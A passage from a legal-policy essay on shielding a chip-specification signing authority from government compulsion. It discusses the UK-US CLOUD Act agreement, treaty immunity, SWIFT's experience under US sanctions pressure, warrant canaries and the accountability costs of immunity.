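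*Cloud Act Agreement between the Governments of the U.S., United Kingdom* (US Department of Justice, 2019) limits the orders that each side may send. An order must concern a serious crime and identify a specific person, account or device. Britain may not intentionally target anyone inside the United States, or US citizens and permanent residents anywhere. The US may not target people in Britain, but this does not protect Britons abroad.

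These limits don't apply to a technical capability notice, which requires a company to build or keep a capability. They cover only data orders for which a government invokes the agreement. Article 11 preserves each government's other powers, and none of the articles mentions decryption.

JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* attributes to the agreement a clause that creates no duty to be able to decrypt data. That wording comes from the American statute, reproduced by GovInfo, under which the terms of an agreement may neither require companies to be able to decrypt data nor prevent them from decrypting it. The statute therefore limits only what negotiators can put into an agreement, and each country may still impose a decryption duty under its own law. The US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*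 confirms this and calls the act "encryption neutral". Susan Landau, a security expert who also testified about the San Bernardino case, told a House hearing in June 2025 that nothing in the act stopped Britain from pursuing such orders, according to Privacy Daily's *Raskin Biggs Ask DOJ to Protect US Encryption Against UK Orders* (2025).

Apple could not have enforced the agreement, because it gives private parties no new rights and the two governments have agreed not to take their disputes about it to any court. It does give the US government leverage, since the Justice Department can refuse to let Britain use it for a whole category of orders, and either side can end it on a month's notice. IAPP's *US lawmakers find bipartisanship in opposition to UK's order on Apple encryption* reports that Representative Andy Biggs wanted to use the termination clause to force new terms. According to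 Nellis, a Reuters reporter, Biggs and the chair of the House Judiciary Committee asked the attorney general to do this. Ending the agreement would restore the American ban on handing data to Britain, so British police would lose a fast route to data held by every American company. The Home Office replied that its arrangements with the US "have long contained safeguards to protect privacy and sovereignty", according to Computer Weekly.

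### Setting one country's law against another's

A host country could protect an authority more deliberately by making it a crime to sign anything on a foreign government's orders. Switzerland already punishes people who carry out official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. A ban on signing under foreign orders would also let the authority use the foreign-law defence in Australia's Act.

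American law offers less protection. The *CLOUD Act* (2018) gives a company 14 days to ask a court to cancel a US demand that might make it break a partner country's law, if the customer is neither American nor living in the US. This applies to demands to disclose data, not to demands to sign code, and by 2025 the only partners were Britain and Australia, according to Lawfare. In other cases, a company would have to rely on the judge's general willingness to respect foreign law. An authority facing conflicting demands from two countries may also obey the one that can hurt it more.

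### Immunity under a treaty

International organisations have stronger protection than companies. Under the UN's 1946 convention on immunities, police may not enter UN premises without consent, nobody may seize UN archives anywhere, and staff are immune from legal process for official acts. Other organisations usually have a headquarters agreement, a treaty in which the host country makes similar promises. If a certifying authority had this status, the host's police could not legally raid the vault holding its signing key, and the host's courts could not legally order it to sign.

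A state can grant immunity to an organisation that governments did not found. The International Committee of the Red Cross is a private association under Swiss law, and Switzerland granted it immunity by agreement in 1993.

A headquarters agreement binds only the host country, so the authority would need promises from other countries too. In the US, a 1945 law gives immunity to organisations the president designates, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that this immunity is no broader than a foreign government's. Foreign governments can face lawsuits over their commercial activity in the US, and charging chip makers for certificates might count as commercial activity.

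Even complete immunity would leave out people and companies that the authority depends on:

- **Suppliers.** The International Criminal Court has a headquarters agreement with the Netherlands. In February 2025 the US sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, and the Associated Press later reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account. Microsoft said that it had never suspended its services to the court. The court nevertheless decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.
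- **Chip factories.** In 2020 the US barred manufacturers everywhere from using American equipment or software to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. An authority with perfect immunity would still need somebody to put its public key into the chips.
- **Staff at home.** Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian expert working for the UN, could not present his human rights report in Geneva because Romania refused to let him travel. In December 1989 the International Court of Justice advised that his immunity applied even against his own government. The revolution that began days later did more for him than the opinion.

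### SWIFT

SWIFT, a Belgium-based network that carries payment messages between banks, shows how an international institution without immunity behaves under pressure. Banks in many countries own it, and the central banks of several countries oversee it. Its members might have seemed too varied for one government to command.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury served SWIFT with subpoenas that did not need a judge's approval. SWIFT kept copies of its European messages at a data centre in Virginia, so it could not easily refuse. It negotiated safeguards, including a rule that analysts could search the data only in terrorism investigations. The programme stayed secret until newspapers revealed it in June 2006. Belgium's privacy regulator then found that SWIFT had broken Belgian law.

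SWIFT responded by building a data centre in Switzerland, and from 2010 it stopped copying messages within Europe to Virginia. About seven months later, in August 2010, an agreement between the EU and the US gave the Treasury access again, with the EU police agency Europol checking each request. Moving the data gave Europeans better safeguards than before, but it didn't keep the Treasury out, because Europe's own governments wanted the programme to continue.

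In March 2012 the EU banned SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. American legislators had been threatening to punish SWIFT if it didn't disconnect them. Most of the banks returned in 2016, after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

The 2018 disconnection is more worrying for a certifying authority. The US had abandoned the nuclear deal and restored its sanctions, while the EU still supported the deal and had updated a law forbidding European companies to obey those sanctions. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks anyway, saying it was acting to protect the stability of the financial system. The European law failed to protect SWIFT from US pressure because SWIFT could not work without American banks and feared losing them more than any European penalty.

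SWIFT's owners came from many countries, but a single management decided whether to disconnect a bank. Signers in several countries would be harder to coerce if each made its own decision, but the United States could still pressure them if they all depended on American customers or chip-design software.

### Public orders, judges and the right to object

Procedural rules can't guarantee that a signer wins, but they can give it time and an audience. The laws discussed so far differ a good deal:

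| Order | Public? | Who checks it first | Technical advice | Objecting before complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order against Apple, 2016 | Yes | A judge | None required | Allowed |
| US section 702 directive | No | A court approves the general rules only | The court may appoint an expert | Allowed, but Yahoo had to comply during its appeal |
| UK technical capability notice | No | A Judicial Commissioner | A board, if the company asks for a review | Allowed, but the company may not make changes that reduce its ability to help |
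| Australian capability notice | No | Two ministers | An expert, if the company asks for an assessment | At least 28 days to respond, except in urgent cases |

A signer would be best protected if a judge with an independent technical adviser issued the order publicly and let the signer object before complying. None of the four offers all of these protections. The adviser matters because much of the San Bernardino dispute was about whether a tool for one phone would endanger others, and the judge had only the two sides' engineers to rely on.

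Publicity may matter most. Apple's case attracted dozens of outside experts, and the government had to defend its claim that only Apple could open the phone. British judges have disagreed about how much secrecy they can refuse. In April 2025, according to Administrative Court Blog, the tribunal considered itself "bound to accept" the Home Secretary's view of what would harm national security unless that view was irrational or unlawful. In another case that year, it said it would make its own assessment but give her view great weight. Apple had to leave part of the September 2026 hearing, and a lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued on its behalf. Martin notes that the government's dislike of publicity can help, because it may withdraw or settle a case to avoid confirming a notice.

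A signer can also publish a regular statement, called a warrant canary, that it has received no secret orders, and stop publishing it if one arrives. In late 2016 Riseup, an American collective that provides email to activists, let its canary lapse. Users guessed the reason, and in February 2017 Riseup confirmed that it had received two sealed warrants from the FBI.

Canaries raise serious legal doubts because stopping the statement tells people what the gag order forbids the signer to tell them, and a judge might treat that as a disclosure. No US court seems to have decided whether the government could force a signer to keep publishing a false canary. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the government could stop Twitter from publishing exact numbers of national security demands, including a statement that it had received none of a given kind. Australian law makes it a crime to reveal that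 a notice does not exist, so an Australian signer couldn't publish a specific canary.

A warrant canary attached to every signed specification would at least reach chip owners, but they would have to decide what to do when it disappeared. A missing canary doesn't reveal which government gave the order or whether the order affected the specification, and chip owners can't stop using their hardware each time an authority receives a routine request.

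### The case against a complete shield

Governments argue that a lawful warrant should give them access to the data it covers. In the years before San Bernardino, the FBI told companies that it wanted a technical way to reach data it had legal authority to see, not a ban on encryption. Russia told the Strasbourg court that terrorists had used Telegram's secret chats to coordinate a deadly attack in St Petersburg in April 2017, and the judges accepted that fighting such crimes was a legitimate aim. If an authority's rules made such evidence permanently unreachable, the people who wrote them would be overruling both the judge who issued the warrant and the legislature that allowed it.

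A partial reply is that warrants have never guaranteed success. Police may search a house for a letter that the suspect has already burned. In 2016, Europol and the EU's cybersecurity agency said investigators should focus on getting information without breaking its protection, because breaking it might harm other people, though they admitted that decryption is sometimes the only way. I think the government has a stronger argument for compelling a certifying authority to provide one signature for one suspect than for imposing a new rule on everyone.

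The harder objection is that if no state can command the authority, no state can make it correct a mistake. A specification might block a medical program that patients need, or favour the companies that helped to write it. A company's customers can buy from a competitor, but people who depend on proof-checking hardware might have no alternative.

Immunity can protect an organisation even when it causes serious harm. In 2010 UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where about 10,000 people died of it. The UN rejected the victims' claims for compensation, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld the dismissal of their lawsuit because the UN was immune. The secretary-general apologised that December, but no court ever decided whether the UN owed the victims anything. The UN's convention requires the secretary-general to waive an official's immunity when it would obstruct justice, but the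 secretary-general decides whether it would.

An authority could instead make itself accountable to bodies that no single government controls. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, adopted such a system in 2016, when the US government gave up its supervisory role. Groups representing users, companies and governments can together remove its directors, and an independent panel can rule that it has broken its own bylaws. In 2022 ICANN refused Ukraine's request to disable Russia's internet domains, but Ukraine had no legal power over it. American courts can still give ICANN orders, because it is a Californian corporation.
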